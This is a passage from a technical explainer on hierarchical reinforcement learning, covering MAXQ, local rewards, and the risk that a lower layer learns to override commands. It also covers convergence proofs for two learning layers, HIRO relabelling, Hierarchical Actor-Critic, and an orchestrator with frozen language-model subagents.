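|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate to red | Move north | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Get | Navigate to red | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Root | Get | −2 | 12 | 10 |

Navigate is complete once the taxi has moved north, so it adds nothing further. Get still needs the pick-up, which adds −1. Root still needs seven moves and a put-down, which add −8, and the delivery then earns 20, for a total of 12. A direct count gives the same result, since the trip's ten actions add −10 and the delivery earns 20.

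The split lets each subtask leave out information that doesn't affect it. Navigate depends on where the taxi is and where it should go, but not on whether the passenger is on board, so Get and Put can share what it learns. Without such omissions, MAXQ stores 14,000 values for the taxi task, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning. Dietterich tested both versions on a harder task, in which the taxi sometimes slipped sideways and passengers could change their destination. The version without omissions took longer to settle than the flat learner. With them, MAXQ took about 40,000 steps to reach the best policy its hierarchy allowed, roughly half the time the flat learner took to reach the same level.

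A subtask's local reward, or pseudo-reward, should be left out of the value it passes to its parent. Otherwise the parent would count reward that isn't part of the overall task. MAXQ therefore learns two completion values for each subtask. The subtask chooses its actions using the value that includes the pseudo-reward, and the parent uses the one that leaves it out.

The designer may also have to decide which controller receives which part of the task reward. Dietterich gives the taxi a fuel tank, a filling station and a penalty of 20 for running out of fuel. Navigate should not need the fuel level, because Root decides when to refuel. But if Navigate receives the penalty without observing the fuel level, the same move from the same square sometimes gives a reward of -1 and sometimes -21, and Navigate cannot predict which. Dietterich therefore splits the reward by hand, so that the lowest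 level receives the penalty for each move and Root receives the penalty for an empty tank.

### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Even when every controller learns its subtask perfectly, the whole may do badly. Dietterich distinguishes two standards for a hierarchy:

- In a recursively optimal policy, each node's policy is the best for its own subtask, given the policies of the nodes below it.
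- In a hierarchically optimal policy, the whole system earns the most reward that the hierarchy allows.

Recursively optimal and hierarchically optimal policies are not necessarily the best possible, because the hierarchy may rule out the best policy. Dietterich proves that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy if the learning rates shrink suitably and the learner keeps exploring. Learning with fixed options converges to a hierarchically optimal policy.

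For example, a robot in a room with two doors might receive a reward of −1 for every step. One controller has the subtask of leaving the room, and another then drives the robot from the door to the goal.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the local reward is 0 at both doors, the exit controller collects −3 through the near door and −5 through the far one. It learns to take the near door, and the robot needs 13 steps. This is recursively optimal, because neither controller can do better on its own subtask, but not hierarchically optimal, because the same hierarchy permits the 9-step route. The upper layer cannot correct the choice, since its only command is "leave the room".

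Adding a local reward for the far door fixes this. With a bonus b, the far door is worth −5 + b to the exit controller, so any bonus above 2 makes it the better choice. If the robot always starts from the same place, a rough guess at b may be enough.

If the robot can start anywhere in the room, the bonus has to be more precise. The table adds two starting points and shows which door the exit controller would choose under each of three bonuses.

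| Steps to near / far door | Total by near / far door | Better door | Bonus 3 | Bonus 6 | Bonus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 5 | 13 / 9 | Far | Far | Far | Far |
| 2 / 6 | 12 / 10 | Far | Near (wrong) | Far | Far |
| 1 / 9 | 11 / 13 | Near | Near | Near | Far (wrong) |

A bonus of 6 gives the right answer each time because it equals the difference between the remaining distances, 10 and 4. Local rewards of −10 at the near door and −4 at the far door would have the same effect.

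To set these numbers, the designer must know how many steps the rest of the task will take from every state in which the subtask can end. That depends on where the goal is, so a bonus that suits one delivery may be wrong for the next. It also depends on the other controllers. If the controller beyond the near door finds a shortcut and needs 5 steps instead of 10, the whole trip from the original starting point takes 8 steps through the near door and 9 through the far door, but a bonus of 6 would still send the robot to the far door.

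Another fix is to replace "leave the room" with two commands, one for each door. The exit controllers then need only obedience rewards, and the upper layer learns which door to choose. Dietterich points out that earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because each of their subtasks had a single end state. This fix requires a separate subtask for every exit, which becomes impractical if a subtask can end in hundreds of ways.

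### Mistakes in local rewards

In his experiments, Dietterich used a simpler scheme. A subtask received 0 for ending in a goal state and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else. This worked well on his test problems, but he found it easy to define the goal states wrongly.

One of his examples concerns two adjoining rooms, with the final goal in the right-hand one. Suppose the designer counts the right-hand subtask as successful if the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the controller learns to walk back out. The left-hand controller then sends the robot in again, and the two repeat this forever. Each controller collects its full local reward every time, so the fault would not show up in local scores alone.

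Learning can correct the designer's guesses about exit values. Dean and Lin's 1995 method starts with guessed values, solves all the subtasks, and then recalculates the values from the solution. They proved that repeating this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy. However, solving the hierarchy repeatedly may take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy. Dietterich suggests using the parent's current estimate of the end state's value to update the local reward each time a subtask ends during learning. Later methods with advantage-based rewards also compute the lower layer's reward from the upper layer's estimates.

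Some losses come from the hierarchy itself, and no local reward can remove them. In Dietterich's harder taxi task, a passenger could change destination just after the taxi set off, but the taxi finished driving to the old location before choosing again. Dietterich therefore let the system choose again from the top of the hierarchy after every step, once it had learned enough from completed subtasks, and the taxi then reached the best possible performance. In a maze test, the same change helped, but routes were still about one step longer on average than the flat learner's. Sutton and colleagues developed a similar rule for options, which interrupts an option when switching to another is expected to earn more reward.

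### Obedience or a share of the overall reward

Instead of setting local rewards, a designer can train the lower layer on the reward for the whole task. Parr and Russell did this in the late 1990s with hierarchies of abstract machines, partial programs that leave some choices open for learning. Their algorithm scores every choice by its effect on the whole task, and Parr proved that it converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. In the two-door room, it would learn to take the far door without a bonus.

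To choose the best door, the exit controller has to take the goal's location into account, because the value of each door depends on it. In a room of 100 squares with four possible moves, a controller that ignores the goal stores 400 values. If the goal can be in any of 100 places, a controller that accounts for it stores 40,000, and what it learns for one goal does not carry over to the others. Dietterich considers this the central trade-off, and he prefers subtasks that ignore their context because they learn much faster. Subtasks can only save storage this way if some of the state is irrelevant to them. In a maze of Parr's where every feature of the state mattered, MAXQ had to store 52,043 values, while a flat learner needed fewer than 16,704 and Parr reported only 4,300 for his method. MAXQ still converged about ten times faster than the flat learner there.

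The overall reward is also of little use early in training, because the system may not receive any until it first succeeds as a whole. It gives the lower controller no reason to respond to commands, either. Dayan and Hinton describe two systems by Jameson, each with an upper and a lower controller, that learned to balance a pole. In one, the lower controller's reward depended on how closely it followed the path set by the upper controller. In the other, both controllers received the same reward from the task, but the lower one also had to make its predictions of future reward depend on the upper one's output. Both systems balanced the pole for long periods. However, pole balancing is a simple task, so this result is only weak evidence of how either method would work on a robot whose upper layer has information that the lower layer lacks.

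A designer can also combine the two rewards, as in later experiments with neural networks. Suppose the upper layer mistakenly commands "leave by the near door". The lower controller receives a bonus b for obeying, plus a share w of the overall reward, which is −13 through the near door and −9 through the far one. Its total is b − 13w if it obeys and −9w if it doesn't, so it learns to obey only if b is greater than 4w. With b = 2, it obeys and the robot walks four unnecessary steps if w is below 0.5, but it ignores the command and uses the far door if w is larger.

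Ignoring the command helps here only because the upper layer was wrong. If the upper layer had avoided the far door because of a crowd beyond it that the lower controller had no information about, the same reward would teach the lower controller to override a good command. It is therefore safer to penalize the lower layer only for how it carries out a command, including collisions, energy use and falls, and to penalize the upper layer for choosing the wrong command. Dietterich divides the fuel penalty according to this principle.

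Even when the lower layer is rewarded for obeying commands, it may earn more by disobeying, for example if a commanded route carries a high risk of collision. The designer has to decide whether to allow this. If the upper layer must be able to rely on its commands being followed, the reward for obeying has to exceed the most the lower layer could gain by disobeying.

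## Why does learning in one layer disturb learning in another?

When both layers learn at once, each changes the problem the other must solve. The lower layer's skill affects what the upper layer's commands achieve, and the upper layer's choices determine which commands the lower layer trains on.

### How each layer enters the other's equations

Manenti and Iannelli (2026), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, write out this dependence for two layers. In their setting, action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and earns the reward r(s, a). Every T steps, the upper layer issues a subgoal g. In between, the lower layer takes action a with probability π_low(a | s, g, i), where i counts the steps since the command, from 0 to T − 1. The probability that command g, issued in state s, has brought the system to state s′ by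 the time the next command is due is

P_up(s′ | s, g) = Σ ∏ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) π_low(aᵢ | sᵢ, g, i)

The product ∏ covers the T steps of the command, from s₀ = s to s_T = s′. The sum Σ covers every sequence of states and actions possible in between. P describes the machine and its surroundings, which stay the same, but π_low is a factor in every term and changes as the lower layer learns.

Suppose the upper layer commands the lower layer to move two squares along a corridor in two steps. The motors always work, but at each step the lower layer chooses "forward" with probability 0.5 and otherwise stands still, so it arrives on time with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Once it has learned to choose "forward" with probability 0.9, this probability rises to 0.81. The same command is now more likely to succeed, even though the corridor hasn't changed.

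The upper layer's reward depends on the lower layer in the same way:

r_up(s, g) = E[ Σ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

Here γ is the discount, the sum runs over the T steps of the command, and E is the average over everything that might happen while the lower layer follows π_low. The reward for each state and action is fixed, but the lower layer's policy determines which of those rewards the system collects.

The dependence in the other direction is narrower. The lower layer's state consists of s, g and i. While a command is running, g does not change, and what happens next depends only on P and the action. At the last step of a command, a new subgoal g′ arrives, with the probability

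P_low(s′, g′ | s, g, a) = P(s′ | s, a) π_up(g′ | s)

where π_up is the upper layer's policy. (As printed, the new subgoal depends on s, although the upper layer decides in state s′. The argument is the same either way.) The upper layer's policy therefore enters the lower layer's odds at one step in every T. It matters there because the lower layer also takes into account the local reward it will earn under later commands. If the next command is likely to be "go left", the lower layer can gain by finishing the present one on the left.

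These probabilities leave out how often the upper layer issues each command, and so how much practice the lower layer gets at it.

### Two routes

Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering by route A, 6 for delivering by route B, and nothing if it fails. Its lower layer has just started to learn.

| Route | Reward | Early success rate | Early worth | Success rate after practice | Worth after practice |
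|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 2 | 90% | 9 |
| B | 6 | 60% | 3.6 | 90% | 5.4 |

The upper layer tries both routes, estimates their worth correctly, and settles on B. The lower layer then practises only B. Its success rate on A stays at 20 per cent, so the upper layer gets no evidence that A could be worth 9. Practice on B also makes the choice harder to reverse. At first, A would have overtaken B with a success rate above 36 per cent, but once B is worth 5.4, A needs more than 54 per cent.

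Some random exploration helps, but only slowly. If the upper layer picks a route at random for 5 per cent of deliveries, route A gets 2.5 per cent of them. If the lower layer needs 200 attempts to learn route A, those attempts take 8,000 deliveries to accumulate.

Klissarov and colleagues describe a similar "vicious cycle" in systems that learn which states a skill can start from. When a skill fails from some state, the system becomes less likely to use it there, so the skill doesn't get the practice it needs to improve, and over time the system uses it from fewer and fewer states. In 2023, Bagaria and colleagues responded with a bonus for trying skills from the states where practice is most likely to improve them. Designers also commonly begin with a phase in which the upper layer issues commands at random. In the example, route A would then get half of the deliveries, so the lower layer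 would have its 200 attempts after about 400 deliveries.

### Failed attempts and old records

A failure on route A could be due to the route or the driving, and the upper layer cannot distinguish between them. With a success rate of 20 per cent, a door on the route could be locked four times out of five while the lower layer drives perfectly, or the door could always be open while the lower layer usually gets lost. The equation for P_up multiplies P by π_low, so different combinations of the two can give the same P_up.

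More attempts with an unchanged lower layer cannot show which explanation is right, because the expected success rate is 20 per cent under both. Letting the lower layer practise the command would show which is right, since the success rate would rise only if poor driving was the cause. But for the lower layer to get that practice, the upper layer has to keep issuing a command that looks like a poor choice.

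Learning in the lower layer also makes the upper layer's old experience misleading. Many learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. For a single-layer learner, an old record of what followed an action is still accurate, because the machine would respond the same way now. An upper layer's record describes what followed a command, which depended on the lower layer's policy at the time.

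Suppose the store holds 900 attempts at route A from the early period and 100 from after the lower layer mastered it. The success rate across the whole store is 27 per cent, so route A appears to be worth 2.7, less than even the early value of B, although A is now worth 9. The lower layer's own records stay useful for longer because most of them depend only on P, but those from the moment a command changes may contain a subgoal that the upper layer would no longer choose. Some methods relabel the commands in old records, and others avoid the problem by freezing one layer.

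### A proof that both layers can settle

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, describes a form of feudal Q-learning in which the designer fixes the commands and their rewards in advance. Manenti and Iannelli prove that a version of feudal Q-learning converges when both layers learn at once, and they believe theirs is the first such proof for two layers whose updates depend on each other. In an earlier analysis, Carvalho, Melo and Santos made the lower layer's problem independent of the upper layer's policy and assumed that the lower layer would converge.

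The two updates are

Q_up(s, g) ← Q_up(s, g) + β [ R + γᵀ max Q_up(s′, g′) − Q_up(s, g) ]

Q_low(x, a) ← Q_low(x, a) + α [ r_low + γ_low max Q_low(x′, a′) − Q_low(x, a) ]

The upper update is the update for options with a fixed duration, where R is the discounted reward collected over the T steps of the command. In the lower update, x is the lower layer's state (s, g and i), r_low is its local reward and γ_low is its discount. The maximum is taken over the next subgoals g′ in the upper update and over the next actions a′ in the lower one.

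The learning rates (step sizes) α and β both shrink during learning, under the same conditions as in ordinary Q-learning. β must also shrink faster than α, so that β/α approaches zero. For example, if α = 1/n^0.6 and β = 1/n^0.8 at update n, the ratio is about 0.25 after 1,000 updates and 0.06 after a million. Having the upper layer decide less often is not enough to meet this condition, because the condition concerns how far each update moves the estimate.

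With such step sizes, the upper layer's values barely move in the time that the lower layer needs to adjust to them. This lets Manenti and Iannelli analyse the layers separately:

1. They hold the upper layer's values fixed. The lower layer then has a stationary problem, and its values converge to the best ones for that upper layer. To show this, they compare two different sets of lower values. Recalculating every value once from the expected reward and the best next action shrinks the largest difference between the sets to at most γ_low times its size. With γ_low = 0.9, no more than 35 per cent of the difference remains after ten rounds, so every starting point leads to the same values.
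2. They then let the upper layer's values change slowly and treat the lower layer as fully adjusted at every moment. The upper layer's values also converge.

The theorem states that both sets of values converge with probability 1, and that each is then optimal given the other layer's policy. It also states that the values stay finite throughout learning. "Stability" here means only that the values stay finite, not that a robot keeps its balance or stays out of danger while it learns.

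In the second step of their proof, Manenti and Iannelli write that the argument about shrinking differences carries over from the lower layer to the upper one. For the lower layer, both sets of values share the same probabilities and rewards, which cancel out when the sets are compared. But two sets of upper values can lead to different lower policies, and hence to different probabilities and rewards for the upper layer, which do not cancel. Manenti and Iannelli do not work through this difference, so their claim that learning always leads to one particular outcome is less secure than their result for the lower layer alone.

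### What the theorem assumes

Besides the step sizes and a technical condition that keeps the values finite, the theorem requires the following:

- The states, actions and subgoals are finite in number, and the rewards are bounded.
- Each update uses data that the current policies of both layers have just produced.
- Both layers keep trying every option in every state without limit, but do so ever more rarely, until they almost always choose what they rate best.
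- Each layer's policy changes smoothly when its values change. Boltzmann exploration, which gives actions with higher values a gradually higher probability, qualifies. The common ε-greedy rule, which takes the best-rated action except for a small share of random choices, does not, because it switches abruptly when one value overtakes another.

Unlimited exploration prevents the trap in the two-route example because the lower layer never entirely stops practising route A. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes, so 8,000 deliveries would be consistent with it.

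The data have to be current because the proof treats each observed outcome as the present average plus random noise, which cancels out over many updates. Outcomes from an earlier version of the lower layer are wrong in a consistent direction. Old attempts at route A average 2 when the route is now worth 9, and averaging more of them does not remove that error.

Deep learning systems usually violate several of these conditions. A robot with cameras and continuous joint angles does not have a finite list of states, and a replay buffer supplies old data by design. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so correcting the estimate for one state shifts the estimates for others, and the differences between two sets of values need not shrink. Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, point out that guarantees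 of improvement that hold for tables are hard to establish when a learner approximates its values this way.

They also note that many reinforcement learning methods need two learning speeds within a single layer, one for the policy and one for the value function that the policy relies on. Two such layers could require up to four speeds, but Manenti and Iannelli's proof covers only two. Deep hierarchies may still learn well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

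### The grid-world experiments

Manenti and Iannelli tested their method in a simulated grid of rooms. At each step, the agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. The upper layer selected a tile as the subgoal and received a reward whenever the agent moved onto a green target tile. The lower layer received a reward for reaching the selected tile. They ran each setting five times, with 5,000 episodes per run and 300 steps per episode.

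After about 886 episodes, the agent consistently collected a total reward of 49 per episode. If each arrival at the target tile was worth 1, it had learned to step off the tile and back on about every six steps. Flat Q-learning converged to the same total. This compares only final rewards, so it does not show whether the hierarchy learned faster.

The paper's formula gives an initial step size of about 0.49 for the lower layer and about 0.025 for the upper layer. Manenti and Iannelli varied the upper layer's step size while keeping the lower layer's settings fixed. Larger upper-layer steps made learning faster up to a point, but steps that were too large kept the agent from reaching the best total.

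They present this as agreeing with the theorem, and it fits the idea that the lower layer should settle first. But they changed only the scale of the upper layer's steps, not how quickly those steps shrank, so every setting satisfied the theorem's step-size condition. In theory, even the fastest upper layer should eventually reach the best values. The theorem therefore gives little help in choosing step sizes for a run of limited length, and a designer has to find a suitable ratio by experiment.

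In another test, the lower layer received a share of the overall reward in addition to its local reward, and learning became faster. The theorem allows this because the designer can choose any bounded reward for the lower layer. But the task was favourable because it had only one target, so a lower layer that headed for the green tile regardless of its commands would also have scored well. Manenti and Iannelli measured total reward but did not measure whether the lower layer followed its commands.

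Moving the target to a different room made the task much harder. An agent that had already trained on the first target needed about 6,816 episodes to converge, compared with about 8,620 for one that started from scratch. The pretrained agent also reached a better total, and its results varied less during training. While it retrained, only its upper layer explored. Its lower layer always took its highest-rated action, which made the results of the upper layer's commands steadier.

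The 21 per cent saving excludes the 5,000 episodes of earlier training. The pretrained agent needed 11,816 episodes in total, so pretraining is worthwhile only if the first task was worth learning anyway or if more tasks follow. The results also come from a small grid with untuned settings, and five runs are too few to measure the gain precisely.

### Equilibrium and the best flat policy

Manenti and Iannelli also interpret the outcome of learning as the solution of a game in which each layer tries to maximise its own reward. They show that the final pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, so neither layer can do better by changing only its own policy. They argue that it is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, here the upper layer, chooses first and takes into account the follower's best response.

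These two solutions differ in many games, because a leader can sometimes gain by committing to a choice that would not be its best reply if the follower's behaviour were fixed. The argument that they coincide here depends on the Nash equilibrium being unique, so the gap in the proof also affects this claim.

Staying on route B would also be a Nash equilibrium in the usual sense. The upper layer can't do better by choosing A while the lower layer is bad at it, and being bad at A doesn't reduce the lower layer's reward because the upper layer never chooses it. The paper's stricter definition excludes this case because it requires the lower layer's values to be optimal for every command, including those the upper layer never issues.

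Even an equilibrium that meets the stricter definition can perform worse than the best flat policy. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its destination, and an additional −5 for crossing a wet floor. The upper layer issues a command every ten steps. The lower layer earns a local reward of 1 for each step it spends on the commanded tile, so it takes the quickest way there.

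| Plan | Steps to the destination | Extra cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat learner takes the dry route | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Upper layer commands the destination, lower layer crosses the wet floor | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Upper layer first commands a tile halfway along the dry route | 13 | 0 | 13 |

In the last plan, the robot reaches the halfway tile after three steps, waits there until the next command at step 10, and then needs three more steps. The upper layer therefore does better by commanding the destination directly, with a total penalty of 9. The lower layer does better by crossing the wet floor, because it arrives two steps earlier and earns 2 more in local reward. If these are the only plans available, neither layer can improve its own result alone, even though the flat learner's total penalty is only 6.

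As in the two-door room, a large enough share of the overall reward would change the lower layer's choice. Without discounting, any share above two-thirds would make it take the dry route.

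## How is credit divided between layers in practice?

Walking robots and software agents built on language models rarely meet the conditions of the convergence theorem for two layers, so their designers use methods without a convergence guarantee. The simplest method trains the upper layer on the return from the whole task and each lower-layer skill on its own return. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for simulated road traffic.

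This leaves both difficulties from the two-route example unsolved. Old records can be misleading, and either layer may be at fault for a failure. Designers have tried to solve them by freezing a layer, altering the records, and changing how they calculate each layer's reward.

### Freezing the lower layer

With freezing, the designer first trains the lower layer on random commands, using a local reward for carrying them out. The designer then freezes that layer and trains the upper layer on the reward for the whole task. Because the lower layer no longer changes, the upper layer's old records stay valid, and any improvement in the total reward must come from the upper layer's choices.

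Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested freezing on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They compared it with their own method, HIRO, in which both layers keep learning. They also ran an earlier method, SNN4HRL, which trains six movement skills, freezes them, and then trains an upper layer to switch between them. The table gives the average result over ten runs for the best policy each method found.

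| Task | What the robot must do | HIRO | SNN4HRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather | Collect apples (+1 each) and avoid bombs (−1 each) | 3.02 | 1.92 |
| Ant Maze | Walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor | 99% | 0% |
| Ant Push | Go around a block and push it out of the way | 92% | 2% |
| Ant Fall | Push a block into a gap and walk across it | 66% | 0% |

SNN4HRL had 40 million steps of experience, including the training of its skills, while HIRO had at most 10 million. The difference in score on Ant Gather is smaller than HIRO's standard error, but the differences on the other tasks are large. They do not show that freezing the skills lowered SNN4HRL's scores, because SNN4HRL also limits the upper layer to six commands.

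A version of HIRO with a frozen lower layer is a fairer test. Nachum and colleagues trained its lower layer on random commands for 2 million steps, froze it, and then trained the upper layer alone. This version did clearly better than ordinary HIRO on Ant Gather, where the robot moves in much the same way throughout, but worse on the harder navigation tasks. Nachum and colleagues explain that these tasks need different movements at different stages, and that a lower layer that keeps learning can adapt when the robot reaches a new part of the course.

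Freezing the lower layer therefore works best if the designer can predict which movements the task will need. As with the pretrained agent in the grid world, the upper layer also gets steadier results, because the lower layer no longer explores.

### Frozen subagents

Designers of language-model systems have recently adopted the same method. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many turns and can use tools such as web search. In a hierarchy of agents, an orchestrator divides the task among subagents and combines the text they return.

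*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at Moonshot, describes an orchestrator that learns by reinforcement learning while its subagents stay frozen. The subagents are versions of a model saved partway through its training. The orchestrator decides whether to create subagents, what to ask them, and which to run at the same time. Training treats the subagents' answers as observations, like the text of a web page, and adjusts only the orchestrator's decisions. According to Kimi's website, the finished system can direct up to 100 subagents over up to 1,500 coordinated steps.

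The team says it froze the subagents because of "credit assignment ambiguity and training instability". The final answer can be correct even if a subagent gave a bad report, because the orchestrator may have ignored it, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that every subagent worked badly. Training the subagents on the final score too would therefore reward some poor work and punish some good work.

Freezing removes this problem for the subagents, but the orchestrator still has to learn from a rare and delayed reward. The team therefore adds two temporary rewards:

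r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks they complete. Without r_parallel, the orchestrator tended to end up doing everything itself. But r_parallel alone would encourage it to create many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, which r_finish is meant to prevent. An orchestrator could still collect both rewards by handing out trivial subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so only the final result counts by the end.

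The team also limits the time a task may take, and counts only the longest subagent run in each stage. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 steps, although the system took 53. If the orchestrator divided the same work into parts of 18, 17 and 17 steps, the stage would count as 19. Creating more subagents doesn't help unless it shortens the longest part.

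On tasks that required a wide search for information, the system scored 79.0 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single agent. The score combines how many of the required items were found with how many of the answers were right. The system was also up to 4.5 times faster. The comparison does not show how much freezing the subagents raised or lowered performance, because it did not include subagents that had learned alongside the orchestrator.

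The lower layer also changed during training. To save computation, the team first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and later replaced them with larger ones. The replacement would have changed the results of the orchestrator's commands, as happens when a lower layer learns, but only once and at a time the designers chose.

The reverse arrangement freezes the upper layer. *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey from 2025, describes subagents that learn to search for documents for a frozen main agent. In the second training stage of one such system, QAgent, the subagent earns a reward of 1 if the main agent answers correctly using the documents the subagent found, and 0 otherwise. The reward measures whether the documents were useful, and because the main agent never changes, the same documents remain equally useful throughout training. But the subagent may learn to suit the weaknesses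 of that particular main agent, and would then need retraining if the designer replaced the main agent.

### Relabelling old commands

If both layers keep learning, the designer can correct the upper layer's records. HIRO replaces the command in an old record with a command that would make the current lower layer behave as the earlier version did.

In HIRO, the upper layer issues a new command g every c steps. The command is a desired change in the robot's position and in the positions of its limbs, such as "two metres forward with the left front leg raised". After each step, a fixed rule subtracts the movement that the robot has just made, so that the target stays in the same place. The lower layer's reward is the negative of the remaining distance:

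r_low = −‖s + g − s′‖

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. As in feudal learning, the lower layer can learn from this reward before the robot has made any progress on the whole task.

The upper layer stores a record of each command with the states that the robot passed through, the lower layer's actions, and the task reward. Before using a record for training, HIRO looks for the command g̃ that makes the recorded actions most likely under the lower layer's current policy. If the lower layer adds ordinary Gaussian noise to its actions, this is the command that maximises

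−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − π_low(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

The sum runs over the c steps of the command. In each term, aᵢ is the recorded action and π_low(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current lower layer would choose in the same state, given what remains of the candidate command.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a line and each command lasts two steps. Early in training, the upper layer commanded it to move 8 metres, but the untrained lower layer moved it 1 metre at each step, for a total of 2 metres. The lower layer has since learned to cover half of the remaining distance at every step. The table compares four possible replacements for the old command.

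| Candidate command | What the current lower layer would do at the recorded positions | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m (the original) | 4 m, then 3.5 m | 15.25 |
| 4 m | 2 m, then 1.5 m | 1.25 |
| 2.5 m | 1.25 m, then 0.75 m | 0.125 |
| 2 m (the distance covered) | 1 m, then 0.5 m | 0.25 |

HIRO would change only the command in the record, to 2.5 metres. The corrected record fits the current lower layer well, since a command of 2.5 metres would now move the robot 1.875 metres, close to the 2 metres in the record. The upper layer would have learned from the original record that a command of 8 metres moves the robot 2 metres, although it now moves the robot 6.

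Searching all possible commands would take too long, so HIRO tries ten: the original command, the change that actually took place, and eight random variations on that change. The result is therefore approximate, and sometimes no command would make the current lower layer repeat what an untrained one did.

Nachum and colleagues also tried a correction that is exact on average. It keeps the original command and weights each record by how much more or less likely the recorded actions have become. These changes in likelihood multiply over the steps of a command. For a command of ten actions, the weight is 1,024 if each action is now twice as likely as before and 1/1,024 if each is half as likely. A few records then outweigh all the others, and the method did not work well.

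Nachum and colleagues measured the benefit of relabelling by training HIRO without it. This version still did quite well on the easier tasks, so misleading records may do little harm in simple tasks, but relabelling made a considerable difference on Ant Push and Ant Fall. The frozen version's advantage on Ant Gather suggests, as Nachum and colleagues acknowledge, that relabelling doesn't fully correct for changes in the lower layer.

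They also relabelled the lower layer's records with random commands, to give it practice at commands it had never received. This made learning faster at first, but performance soon stopped improving. They attribute this to the lower layer having to learn to carry out almost any conceivable command, when the upper layer needed only some of them. Dayan and Hinton had described the same drawback in feudal learning.

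HIRO needs a state in which distances are meaningful. The distance between two positions of a robot's body reasonably measures how far it has to move, but the distance between two camera images does not. Relabelling corrects only the upper layer's past experience, so in the two-route example it would not give the lower layer any more practice on route A.

### Treating the outcome as the command

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced another way of altering the records at about the same time. Its method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, trains each upper layer as though the layers below it were already perfect. If the upper layer commands the robot to go to one place and it ends up in another, the method records the second place as the command. A perfect lower layer would have reached the place it was commanded to reach, so the record stays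 valid as the real lower layer improves.

Each layer has a limited number of attempts, H, to reach its goal. Every attempt that doesn't reach the goal earns −1, and the one that does earns 0, so the layers learn to take short routes. Suppose that H is 5 and a robot with two layers is heading for a flag. From state s₂, the upper layer commands the subgoal g₂. The lower layer takes five actions but only gets as far as s₃. The robot continues, and the run ends at s₅, still short of the flag. The failed attempt can give the upper layer three records:

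| Record | Start | Command | Reached | Goal | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight action | s₂ | s₃ | s₃ | Flag | −1 | γ |
| Hindsight goal | s₂ | s₃ | s₃ | s₅ | −1 | γ |
| Subgoal test | s₂ | g₂ | s₃ | Flag | −5 | 0 |

The hindsight action record replaces the command, as described above. The upper layer learns from this record that s₃ is one command away from s₂ and that this command did not reach the flag.

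The hindsight goal record also replaces the goal with s₅, as if the robot had been trying to reach it all along. The attempt from s₂ still earns −1 because it ended at s₃, but the last attempt of the run reached s₅ and earns 0. Every run therefore contains at least one success to learn from, even if the robot never comes near the flag. The lower layer gets similar records. Its five actions all earn −1 for missing g₂, but in copies of the records with s₃ as the goal, the fifth action earns 0.

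The subgoal test record keeps the original command and penalises the upper layer for it. Levy and colleagues tested about 30 per cent of commands. During a test, the lower layer follows its current policy without random exploration, and if it misses the subgoal, the upper layer loses H points, in this case 5. The discount is 0, so later events do not affect the estimate.

The tests are necessary because the hindsight records contain only places the robot reached within H actions. The upper layer gets no evidence about more distant places, and its neural network may happen to give them high values. When Levy and colleagues left the tests out, the upper layers always learned to set subgoals that were too far away. Penalising every miss, including misses while the lower layer was exploring, also gave worse results, probably because random exploration makes distant subgoals harder to hit, so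 the upper layer learns to choose subgoals that are too close.

A test can also fail because the lower layer has not yet learned to reach a subgoal that is within range. The upper layer's estimate of the subgoal's value is then a weighted average of the hindsight records and the failed tests. If the subgoal is worth −3 in the hindsight records, and one record in ten is a failed test worth −5, the estimate is −3.2. The upper layer becomes slightly less likely to choose that subgoal but can still choose it.

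Levy and colleagues tested hierarchies with one, two and three layers on grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks, which included swinging up a pendulum, moving a robot arm, and walking an ant through four rooms. Three layers did better than two on every task, and two did better than one. They report that their method was the first to train three layers at once on tasks with continuous states and actions. In the robot tasks, each layer had 10 attempts in the three-layer version and generally 20 to 30 in the two-layer version. Three layers with 10 attempts each can cover up to 1,000 motor actions, although no layer has to plan more than 10 steps ahead.

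Two-layer Hierarchical Actor-Critic also clearly outperformed HIRO on three of the robot tasks. Levy and colleagues suggest that HIRO's upper layer may need the lower layer to settle first, because HIRO evaluates the upper layer's commands by what the current lower layer can do. But HIRO also lacked the hindsight goal records, which help greatly when successes are rare, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered more.

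*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two ways of altering commands on another task, a U-shaped ant maze, and found the reverse order. Averaged over five runs, both led to faster learning than unaltered records, but HIRO's did better.

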